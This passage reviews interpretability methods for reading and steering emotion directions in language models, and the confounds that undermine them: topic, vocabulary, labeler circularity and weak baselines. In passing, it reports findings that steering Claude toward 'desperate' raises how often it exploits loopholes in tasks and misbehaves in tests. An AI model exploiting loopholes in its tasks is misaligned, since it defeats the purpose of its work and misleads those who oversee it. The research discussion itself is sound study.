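# Confounds and illusions in probing and steering emotion in language models

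## How do researchers read and steer emotion inside a language model?

Probing and steering are two ways to study what a language model computes as it produces output. In probing, researchers record the numbers inside the model while it processes a text and test whether those numbers predict some property of the text, such as whether a character is angry. In steering, they change the numbers while the model runs and look at what it writes. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied both methods to emotion. They reported directions inside models that correspond to happiness, fear or desperation, and found that steering a model along one of these directions changes its tone and sometimes its decisions.

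Emotion in text rarely appears alone, which makes the results hard to interpret. Angry passages, for example, tend to contain angry words, heavy punctuation and certain kinds of events. A feature that accompanies the emotion and could produce the same result on its own is a confound. Researchers can study what these directions track without settling whether a model feels anything.

### Tokens, layers and activations

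A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention unit brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward unit then processes every token separately. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write the update for one token as

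h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the token's list of numbers after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention unit and m(l) the output of the feed-forward unit. Each layer adds to the list and leaves the earlier total in place. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most emotion studies measure and intervene there. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

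An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. An emotion direction, which many papers call an "emotion vector", is an arrow that researchers associate with an emotion.

Results depend on which layer and which token researchers read. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained classifiers on about 400,000 short texts, which another language model had sorted into six emotions and a neutral category. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accuracy was 14% (chance) before the first layer, 64% a quarter of the way through the layers, and 80% at three quarters. Zhang and Zhong read only the last token, and before the first layer that token holds no information about the words in front of it. The chance result therefore doesn't show that individual words carry no emotion.

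### How Anthropic built its emotion directions

The best-known case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". They paired each word with 100 everyday topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or a neighbor who wants to install a fence. The model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each pairing about a character with that emotion, which gave 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all.

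Under the prompt's rules, the writer could not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms and had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent check has bounced takes his gaming console and headphones to a pawn shop, chewing his cheek until it bleeds.

Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over all stories for one emotion, and subtracted the mean over emotions:

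v(e) = μ(e) − (1/171) · [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(171)]

Here μ(e) is the average activation for emotion e, and v(e) is its direction. Finally, they removed from each direction the main patterns of variation found in neutral dialogues. They used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most analyses.

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as their form and their author's habits. The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, so it should also remove most of the influence of topic. The remainder for "angry" is how angry stories differ from the average across all 171 emotions, not how they differ from unemotional text.

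This is a version of the difference of means, the usual way to obtain a direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the plain form, which is the average activation on texts with a property minus the average on comparison texts. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses a similar method with 7,417 human-written comments and eight emotions, but subtracts the mean of the other seven emotions instead of the mean of all eight. The two subtractions give vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length, by a factor of 7/8 for eight emotions and 170/171 for 171.

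Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the directions encode the broad concept of an emotion, respond to it across many contexts, and causally influence what the model does, including its stated preferences and its rate of misbehavior in tests. They call this "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behavior that are modeled on humans under an emotion and caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. They say their results do not imply that the model has any subjective experience. The activity they found tracks whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a fictional character, and they found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. They concede that some confounds from the story dataset probably remain in the directions.

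### Reading an emotion

To read an emotion, researchers multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products:

score = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

A high score means the activation extends far along the direction. Scoring activations this way is the simplest linear probe. Researchers can also train a linear probe, as Tak and colleagues did when they fitted the classifier y = Wᵀx + b, in which x is the activation, each column of W is a direction for one emotion, b is a set of constants and y holds the scores. Zhang and Zhong's probes are small two-layer networks, which can pick up combinations that no single direction captures, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence for an emotion direction in the strict sense.

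Training a probe and subtracting means give different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set out the relation between them. The difference of means, Δμ, ignores how widely texts of the same class are scattered. The Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for separating two groups, corrects for that scatter:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ records how activations vary within each class. The correction plays down dimensions in which texts of one class already differ a lot among themselves.

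Researchers often measure a probe's success by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.0. An AUROC of 0.85 for anger means the probe scores a random angry text higher than a random text without anger 85% of the time. The result depends heavily on the choice of negatives, because an angry rant is much easier to tell from a tax form than from a frightened plea.

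### Changing the activations

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. With u for the direction scaled to length one, Sadeghi and Becker write it as

h′ = h + α‖h‖u

where ‖h‖ is the length (norm) of the activation and α is the steering strength. At α = 0.1 the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation itself. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Sofroniew and colleagues use nearly the same scale, except that they take the average norm at that layer over a large dataset. Strengths from different papers do not compare directly, though. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses values between 0.005 and 0.05 but applies them at every layer, and since the residual stream is a running total, the additions pile up.

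As a basic check, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model "How does he feel?" with no context and steered at strength 0.5 over the opening of the answer. Without steering, the model described a frustrated and defeated man. With the "calm" direction, it described a man leaning back with his hands behind his head. Across the emotions they tested, steering reliably raised the probability of the matching emotion word. They also asked "What just happened?" to check whether fragments of the training stories would leak into the answers. No fragments appeared, and the steered model still mostly replied that it had no context.

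Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

After ablation, the score along u is exactly zero. To remove several directions at once, researchers subtract VVᵀh from h, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses this form in a study of questions about cause and effect. If the model's behavior changes after ablation, the deleted part affected that behavior.

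Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

h(target) ← h(source)

Tak and colleagues gave models short accounts of emotional events, asked for the emotion, and then replaced activations at the last token with those from an account of a different emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching the residual stream had no effect in early layers, but from about layer 10 onward it usually switched the answer to the other account's emotion. Patching only the output of the attention units caused the switch around layers 9 to 11 but not in the final layers. This locates the stage at which the model gathers information about the emotion from the text, but it does not isolate an emotion direction, because a patch copies everything in the activation, including any preparation for the answer word.

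### How a confound gets in

A model with only three numbers per activation can show the problem. Suppose one number rises with the anger of the text, one with the presence of anger words, and one with a topic, such as quarrels between neighbors. A researcher collects angry texts whose activations average (1, 2, 1.5) and calm texts whose activations average (0, 0, 1). The angry texts contain many anger words and are slightly more often about quarrels between neighbors. The difference of means is (1, 2, 0.5).

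The researcher then uses the "anger" direction to score two new texts. The first is angry but contains no anger word. Its activation is (1, 0, 0), so its score is 1×1 + 2×0 + 0.5×0 = 1. The second is calm but mentions the word "furious". Its activation is (0, 2, 0), so its score is 1×0 + 2×2 + 0.5×0 = 4, four times the angry text's score.

A routine test would miss this because the angry texts in the original collection score 5.75 on average and the calm ones 0.5, so new texts from the same source could give an AUROC close to 1.0. A trained probe might not do better. If topic varies ten times as much within each set as the other two properties do, the Fisher discriminant shrinks the topic component from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the word component at 2, and both scores stay the same.

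The same flaw affects interventions. Steering along (1, 2, 0.5) adds twice as much "anger word" as anger. Ablating that direction from the wordless angry text (1, 0, 0) leaves about (0.81, −0.38, −0.10), so four fifths of the anger remains. A researcher who saw no change in behavior might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use anger.

The three numbers in this example have labels, but a real model has thousands of unlabeled numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them which part of a direction represents emotion and which part represents vocabulary.

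### Three claims that need different evidence

Researchers who study emotion directions often conflate three claims: that activations contain information about an emotion, that the model uses this information, and that a particular direction represents the emotion rather than something correlated with it.

A high AUROC on new texts is evidence that the information is present, but it is little evidence of which direction carries it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions. In the toy model, the pure anger direction (1, 0, 0), the pure word direction (0, 1, 0) and the mixture (1, 2, 0.5) all separate the averages of the two collections.

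A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing studies from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by ablation, patching or steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and for positive versus negative sentiment, at an equal side effect on neutral text. The best direction for probing differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, and directions closer to the difference of means worked better for steering. Successful steering shows that moving activations along a direction can change the output, but it leaves open whether the model's activations move along that direction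 without intervention.

Finding a direction and showing that the model uses it does not establish what the direction represents. A model could rely heavily on a direction that mostly encodes vocabulary, and steering with it would still produce angry prose. The "How does he feel?" check cannot rule this out, since a direction built only from the emotion word should also make that word more probable. Banning the word from the stories does not solve the problem either. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied the Anthropic recipe to fixed word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. It used stories for 12 emotions that another researcher had generated under the same ban. Even with no language model processing the stories, the directions separated each emotion from the other eleven at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

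Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence on this point from prompts that keep the wording almost constant. When a user reports taking Tylenol and feeling great, the score for "terrified" in late layers is higher if the dose is 8,000 milligrams than if it is 1,000. Averaged word vectors are unlikely to produce this difference, so the direction responds to what the sentence means. But we can't tell from these prompts whether it responds to terror or simply to danger.

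## Does a high probe score show that the model has and uses the information?

A linear probe can score perfectly on its training texts without having found anything. With two classes, it sorts texts by the sign of w · x + b, where x is the activation. In d dimensions, w contains d numbers and b is one more, so training can adjust d + 1 numbers. Each training text sets one condition:

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

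where yᵢ is +1 for an angry text and −1 for a calm one. If there are at most d + 1 texts and their activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution for every possible assignment of labels. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three points that don't lie in a row, whichever of them someone calls angry. With four points this can fail, since no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

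Emotion studies often use far fewer texts than the limit. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) trained probes on 80 texts, ten for each of eight emotions, in models whose activations have between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. Even for the smallest activations, a probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers to fit 80 labels, so it could fit them perfectly even if they had been assigned at random.

Collecting more texts helps only gradually. With 2(d + 1) texts in general position, a linear probe can still fit exactly half of all possible labelings. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained their probes on 3,200 descriptions of emotional situations, each represented by 3,072 numbers. Because 3,200 is only slightly more than d + 1, which is 3,073 here, a linear probe could perfectly fit almost any division of those texts into two classes.

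### What cross-validation repairs

Researchers therefore score probes on texts held out of training. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the texts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If the labels were shuffled, Keeman's probes would still fit their 64 training texts but would score near chance on the other 16. With the real labels, they reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out texts in all six models, so chance fitting can't explain the result.

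Keeman reports the score from the best of 16 to 42 layers, which biases it upward. Keeman also compares these AUROC scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which is the accuracy of guessing among eight emotions, whereas guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. These problems matter little for a score of 0.998, but they would matter for a score of 0.6.

Cross-validation does nothing about a feature that the training and test texts share, such as the explicit emotion words in Keeman's 80 texts.

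The corpus that Zhang and Zhong built shows how such a feature can arise by accident. They had a large model, Qwen3-32B, sort 300,000 Reddit comments by emotion. Too few comments expressed fear or surprise, so the same model rewrote neutral comments to add an emotion and composed about 60,000 new posts. Zhang and Zhong merged everything and set aside 10% for testing. In the merged corpus, Qwen wrote or rewrote 77% of the fear texts but only 18% of the neutral ones. A classifier that knew only whether a text had passed through Qwen, and nothing about emotion, would separate fear from neutral with an AUROC of

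½ · (1 + 0.77 − 0.18) ≈ 0.80

if ties count as half. The test texts have the same imbalance, so the test can't expose this shortcut. It can't account for the whole result either, because Qwen's share is nearly the same for fear (77%) and surprise (75%), and the probes had to tell those two apart as well.

The labels have a similar problem. Qwen3-32B labeled both the training and the test texts, so a probe that reproduces its mistakes is scored as correct. One possible mistake is a comment that Zhang and Zhong print as an example of sadness, which calls some unnamed things beautiful and the person addressed amazing. They acknowledge that the method may be circular, since they also probed smaller Qwen models. But sharing a model family with the labeler seems to have only a small effect, because probes reached 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, from a different developer, and 81% on Qwen3-8B.

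### Holding out whole topics and sources

To find out whether a probe depends on a shared feature, researchers have to keep every example with that feature out of training. Zhang and Zhong could have trained on the texts Qwen wrote and tested on the comments people wrote. To check whether a probe depends on topic, they could have trained on some situations and tested on others.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short vignettes that suit this purpose, with four for each combination of eight emotions and six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or a failure in medical care. In a random five-fold split, the training set will usually include at least two of the three other vignettes that share a test vignette's emotion and kind of situation. If researchers instead hold out all 32 vignettes about financial betrayal, the probe has to recognize rage about financial betrayal using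 only what it learned from other situations. Keeman argues that three kinds of situation are too few, because a feature that responds to financial betrayal could be mistaken for one that responds to emotion. Having six also allows more of these tests and makes it easier to spot a result that depends on one odd situation.

An earlier attempt at such a check was inconclusive. Keeman tested whether texts with the same emotion but different topics have more similar activations than texts with different emotions, using 96 vignettes with three topics per emotion. None of the 48 tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but Keeman estimated that they had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the observed size.

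Emotion scores that improve a classifier on one kind of text may not help on another. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* describes classifiers that correct the answers of two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on whether a text is positive or negative. One version of the classifier uses only the model's own preference between the two labels. Another also uses emotion scores, which measure how far the activation extends along eight emotion directions. On tweets, adding these scores raised accuracy by 6.26 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.55 for the larger. The researchers then applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to 20,000 Amazon reviews. There, the scores raised accuracy by only 0.52 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.30 points for the larger. Classifiers trained on film reviews transferred better, with gains of 1.04 points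 for the smaller model and 0.10 for the larger on new film reviews, and 1.58 and 0.04 on Amazon reviews. This may be because film reviews resemble product reviews more than tweets do.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can also manufacture a high score by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that read the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. Knowledge of grammar is useless here. A probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined

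selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared several probes:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task. But the large network learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking the network helped, but dropout, a popular way to limit memorization, did not reliably help. Zhang and Zhong's emotion probes are also small networks, and a control task would show how much of their scores comes from memorization.

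Selectivity has its own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, unlike real language, is trivial because each word has the same tag in every context. A lookup table can solve it with no learned parameters by storing each training word's tag and guessing the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. If it did, the same probe should learn the random tags equally well from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest otherwise, since their linear probe reached 71.2% on random tags in ELMo's first layer and 65.2% in its second. Individual words seem to be easier to recognize in the first layer, which would make the score depend partly on ELMo.

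A probe that detects the word "furious" would count as highly selective for emotion, because it would do well on the real task and badly on random labels. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates a representation that genuinely encodes the target property, but for emotion this claim is too strong.

The original design also doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on words that recur, and an emotion label applies to a whole text. If researchers give each text a random emotion, no probe can learn anything that applies to new texts. Held-out accuracy on the random labels then falls to chance, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real emotion labels minus chance. A useful control would attach the random labels to something that recurs. With Anthropic's stories, researchers could assign a random label to each of the 100 topics and test the probe on new stories about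 the same topics. A high control score would mean that the probe can easily recognize topics and memorize their labels, so a high emotion score would need a test on held-out topics before anyone could trust it.

### Baselines better than guessing

Most papers compare a probe with chance, which is very easy to beat. Bollepally and colleagues trained probes to distinguish ten emotions from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, where guessing gives 10%. Their best probe reached 63.6% on 800 held-out texts. They also trained a classifier that uses no language model and only counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, and it reached 54.6%. So word counts alone account for 44.6 of the 53.6 points above chance, and the activations add nine.

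Even those nine points may come from the model's embedding table, which holds the fixed list of numbers the model starts from for each token, rather than from anything it computes from the sentence. The table already contains information about which words have similar meanings. A word counter trained on 3,200 short texts can't learn that "livid" and "furious" mean nearly the same thing if one of them rarely appears in those texts.

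Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, tested how well emotion directions can be built from the embedding table alone. Hollowell applied Anthropic's recipe for emotion directions to six versions of Google's Gemma 2, then repeated it with each token's starting numbers from the embedding table in place of activations, so that no layer of the model ran. Directions from the embedding table correlated at 0.48 to 0.51 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (its valence), and directions from two-thirds of the way through the layers correlated at 0.71 to 0.78. The directions therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in ratings (the correlation squared) before any layer runs, and 50% to 60% by the later layer. Directions from the embedding table barely tracked arousal, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.18,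 against 0.36 to 0.67 in the later layer. The layers clearly add something, but a paper that reported only the later figures would overstate their contribution.

Another useful baseline is an untrained model with the same layers but random weights. Its layers still carry information about which tokens appeared, so a probe trained on them may score well above chance. Only the amount by which the trained model's probe beats that score is evidence of what the model learned in training.

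Random features answer a narrower question, namely whether it matters which numbers the probe receives. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative tweets. Some probes received the eight emotion scores, some received scores from a random seven-dimensional subspace, and some received the full activation:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy, 0.5B | AUROC, 0.5B | Accuracy, 3B | AUROC, 3B |
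|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion scores | 88.66% | 0.958 | 90.70% | 0.961 |
| Random scores | 53.11% | 0.740 | 54.22% | 0.753 |
| Full activation | 91.70% | 0.974 | 93.46% | 0.982 |

Eight emotion scores recover nearly as much as the full activation, which has 896 numbers in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger. The random scores also carry a fair amount of information about sentiment, with an AUROC of about 0.75, although their accuracy makes them look worthless. On film reviews the gap in accuracy was smaller, with emotion scores reaching 81.88% and 79.13% and random ones 63.08% and 62.00%.

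These probes were trained on sentiment labels, so the result shows only that emotion scores contain information about sentiment, not whether Qwen uses that information when asked to judge a tweet.

### From presence to use

A probe can read information accurately from a model even when a particular steering method gives little control over it. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports on a model that listens and speaks at the same time. A probe told angry, happy and surprised speech apart with 67.8% accuracy at layer 24, where chance is 33.3%. But the steering directions for the three emotions were so similar that adding any of them had much the same effect. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes directions for empathy that probes could read in every model tested. Steering along them changed the text considerably, but a classifier's empathy score for the text rose only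 partway in some models and hardly at all in others.

Bollepally and colleagues looked for signs of use without intervening on the model. While Llama wrote replies to emotional messages, it gave each emotion-related token in the message 1.89 times as much attention as each other token. They point out that attention shows where the model takes information from, but not what effect that information has. They also found that replies scored lower on the user's emotion than the messages did, with the largest gap for anger. This doesn't count against use, because a model that used the information to write a good reply to an angry person wouldn't need to express anger itself.

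### Removing the emotion subspace

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* removes the emotion directions and checks whether Qwen still recognizes sentiment. Each direction is one emotion's average minus the mean of the other seven, so the eight directions sum to zero and span at most seven dimensions.

The researchers removed this seven-dimensional subspace from every token of the text at one middle layer and asked the model to label 600 tweets. Accuracy fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model (from 87.17% to 77.83%) and by 9.67 points in the larger (from 87.50% to 77.83%). Removing random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered accuracy by 0.78 points in the smaller model and 0.46 in the larger.

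This looks like strong evidence that the model uses its emotion directions, but the two kinds of removal differ greatly in size. The expected size of a random removal follows from symmetry. Choose d perpendicular axes at random in a space of d dimensions. The squared components of an activation along these axes add up to its squared length, and no axis is special, so each has an expected share of 1/d. Seven of them have an expected share of

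7/896 ≈ 0.78% in the smaller model and 7/2048 ≈ 0.34% in the larger.

The measured shares were 0.77% and 0.35%. The emotion subspace contained 4.66% and 8.10%, about 6 and 23 times as much. Activations are spread very unevenly across directions, so any subspace built from real texts is likely to contain more of them than a random one.

To correct for this, the researchers removed only part of each tweet's emotion component, so that the squared size of the change matched that of a random removal. They repeated this for 50 random subspaces.

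| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Share removed, emotion subspace | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Share removed, random subspace | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy loss, full emotion removal | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Accuracy loss, random removal | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Extra loss from emotion removal at equal size | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

On 600 tweets, the extra losses were about 14 and 7 tweets. Both remained statistically significant after correcting for eight tests, but a stricter method gave an interval for the larger model that includes zero. On 600 film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after the correction. The researchers treat both analyses as exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the tweets in earlier work.

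The matched test removed only part of the emotion component, so it doesn't show that size explains most of the original nine-point losses. Removing a fraction β of a component multiplies the squared size of the change by β², so matching required a β of roughly √(0.77/4.66) ≈ 0.41 in the smaller model and √(0.35/8.10) ≈ 0.21 in the larger. This left about three fifths of the component in place in the smaller model and four fifths in the larger. Total losses in the matched test were 3.17 and 1.56 points, close to the full losses multiplied by β (3.8 and 2.0), which could happen even if the subspace really matters.

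The matched test shows that, for tweets, a small change inside the emotion subspace does more harm than an equally small change in a random subspace. It doesn't show whether a large random change would also cause a nine-point drop. Researchers could test this by removing random subspaces large enough to take out as much of the activation as full emotion removal does, which would be about 42 dimensions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger. Random subspaces are also a weak baseline. The emotion directions overlap heavily with a direction for positive versus negative sentiment, so the damage may come from removing sentiment rather than anything specific to emotions.

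Even with the whole subspace removed, the models labeled almost 78% of the tweets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Information about sentiment must also exist outside the subspace, or later layers must be able to recover it.

Cruder removals also raise the question of whether the size of the disturbance explains the effect. Keeman switched off the attention or feed-forward units of one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, losing the attention units of layer 9 cut accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words. When Keeman replaced the units' output with noise instead, even more layers appeared critical. Keeman takes this as confirmation that the method of removal didn't create the pattern, but the same result would occur if any large disturbance harmed the model. Tak and colleagues ran a more informative check by testing the layers that mattered for emotion on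 another task with a similar sentence structure. The final layers were critical for that task instead, which makes general damage a less likely explanation of their result.

### Patching in a different emotion

Patching avoids one problem of removal because it inserts an activation from a real text instead of damaging the original one. An experiment by Keeman shows that patching results can still be hard to interpret.

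Keeman adapted the method of Tak and colleagues. The prompt contains two worked examples and a text, then ends with "Answer:", and the model names an emotion. Keeman copied the activation at that final colon from the model's run on a text with explicit emotion words into its run on a vignette without them. The two texts had the same emotion in 8 pairs and different emotions, such as rage and grief, in 17. At the best layer, same-emotion patches succeeded in 7 of 8 pairs in each of the three models with detailed figures, and different-emotion patches succeeded in all 17.

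Keeman calls this result counterintuitive and treats it as the key to the experiment. In Keeman's interpretation, the patch carries a general signal that the content is emotionally significant, rather than a particular emotion, and the model then works out the correct emotion from the vignette. A rage patch would therefore help the model recognize grief. Keeman sees this as causal evidence that models use separate mechanisms to detect emotional significance and to identify the emotion.

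The difference between the two rates is too small to interpret because it comes from one failure among 25 pairs. If both kinds of patch worked equally well, there would be a 32% chance (8/25) of that failure being among the 8 same-emotion pairs. The agreement between models adds little evidence if they were all tested on the same pairs.

A larger problem is the definition of success. Keeman describes the measurement as whether the model's prediction shifts toward the source emotion, and a caption to the results repeats this. By that definition, a rage patch succeeds if the model answers "rage" for the grief vignette. Seventeen successes in 17 pairs would then mean that the patch carried the specific emotion every time, but Keeman concludes the opposite. That conclusion requires success to mean that the model correctly names the vignette's own emotion.

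Under the stated definition, the patch may have produced this result simply by copying an answer word that the model had already prepared at the colon. Tak and colleagues note that patches in the last layers are bound to succeed for this kind of reason, because the residual stream has gathered nearly everything by then. Keeman's best layers were the 9th of 16, the 26th of 32 and the 26th of 42, so at least the second is late. In the original version of the experiment, patches from the middle layers onward also usually switched the answer to the source's emotion.

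Keeman's other patching results fit this explanation. Patches succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases when both texts contained emotion words, and in 44.6% to 62.5% when neither did. Models name the emotion less reliably when the text has no emotion words, so the copied answer would more often have been wrong before patching.

If success instead means naming the vignette's own emotion, a patch with no effect would look successful whenever the model already had the right answer. Tak and colleagues kept only texts that the model classified correctly, so such a patch would succeed in 17 of 17 pairs. The patch might also carry something unrelated to emotion, such as a tendency to answer with one word from the list. Keeman found that attention at the colon goes mainly to the start of the prompt, punctuation and the labels in the worked examples, so the activation there reflects the format of the task.

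The idea that the patch supplies a general signal also has a problem. Keeman's probes distinguished emotional vignettes from neutral ones almost perfectly within the first 40% of the layers. If the model uses that information, it already has the signal without the patch.

These explanations predict different answers, and patches from neutral texts would help to separate them:

| What the patch carries | Rage patch into a grief vignette | Neutral patch into a grief vignette |
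|---|---|---|
| The prepared answer | "Rage" | Whatever label the model gave the neutral text |
| A signal of emotional significance | "Grief", more often than without a patch | No improvement |
| Readiness to answer in the right format | "Grief", more often than without a patch | The same improvement |
| Nothing relevant | "Grief", as often as without a patch | "Grief", as often as without a patch |

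Keeman had already written 96 neutral vignettes to match the emotional ones. Patching from the neutral vignettes and reporting the model's answer before and after each patch would distinguish between the four possibilities.

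## Is the probe detecting the emotion or the words that name it?

A probe that gives "I am furious about this" a high anger score may be detecting the anger in the sentence or the word "furious". Testing it on more sentences of this kind can't show which, because the emotion and the word always occur together in them. Researchers need texts that contain the emotion without the word, or the word without the emotion.

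Steering with a direction built from such sentences has the same problem. A direction that only makes angry words more likely can still produce angry prose, because the model generates each word based on the text so far and tends to continue in the same tone. Keeman raises this doubt about Anthropic's finding that steering toward "desperate" makes Claude exploit loopholes in its tasks more often.

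The prompt for Anthropic's stories banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Keeman is mistaken to count those stories among the texts that name their target emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories with the same prompt and checked 300 by hand. None of the 300 contained its own emotion word or an obvious variant.

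The stories do contain other verbal cues. In the samples that Sofroniew and colleagues print, one story for "nervous" calls another character "exasperated", one of the 171 emotion words. Characters wipe their palms on their jeans in two of the five stories for "nervous", and someone's jaw goes slack in two of the five for "surprised". A direction built from these stories could rely on mentions of palms and jaws instead of the banned words.

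### Texts without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman compared 80 crowdsourced accounts that name the emotion with 96 vignettes that convey an emotion only through situation and behavior. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the vignettes without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. In one, a woman sits at a kitchen table set for two, across from an untouched plate, a man's photo and a small urn. There are four vignettes for each combination of eight emotions and three topics, and 96 neutral texts cover the same topics.

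Keeman ran these texts through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using the prompt from the patching experiment. The probes read the activation at the prompt's final colon.

Probes trained to separate the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts reached an AUROC of about 1.000 within the first three to six layers of all six models. A probe that could detect only emotion words would have had almost nothing to tell the two sets apart by. The prompt contained two worked examples with emotion words, but these were the same for every text, and removing them for the tuned Llama 1B left the AUROC at 1.000.

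The eight emotions were harder to tell apart without the words that name them. The table gives the AUROC for this task, first for probes that Keeman trained and tested on the same collection, and then for probes trained on one collection and tested on the other.

| Model | With emotion words | Without emotion words | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
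| Llama 1B, tuned | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B, tuned | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Scores within a collection fell by 4.6 to 6.6 points in the small models and by 1.1 to 1.9 points in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms. One detects that something emotional is happening without needing emotion words, and the other identifies which emotion it is and partly depends on those words.

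The probing results don't require two mechanisms. Separating emotional from neutral texts is easier than separating rage from loathing, so a single, moderately good representation would also get the maximum score on the first task and score lower on the second. Keeman cites the patching experiment as further evidence, but that result has several other explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the missing words. The two collections have different authors and styles, and only the vignettes have controlled topics. Any of these differences could make one collection harder to classify. Adding a single emotion word to each vignette and testing again would isolate the effect of the word.

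Keeman's knockout experiment is similarly ambiguous. Switching off the attention units in layer 9 of the tuned Llama 1B cut its accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. For 12 of the model's 16 layers, switching off the attention units cut accuracy on the vignettes by more than 20%, but only one layer had that large an effect on texts with emotion words. Keeman infers that emotion words give the model a shortcut it can use even when damaged. A simpler possibility is that the model was less sure of its answers on the vignettes, so any damage changed more of them.

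### Transfer between the two collections

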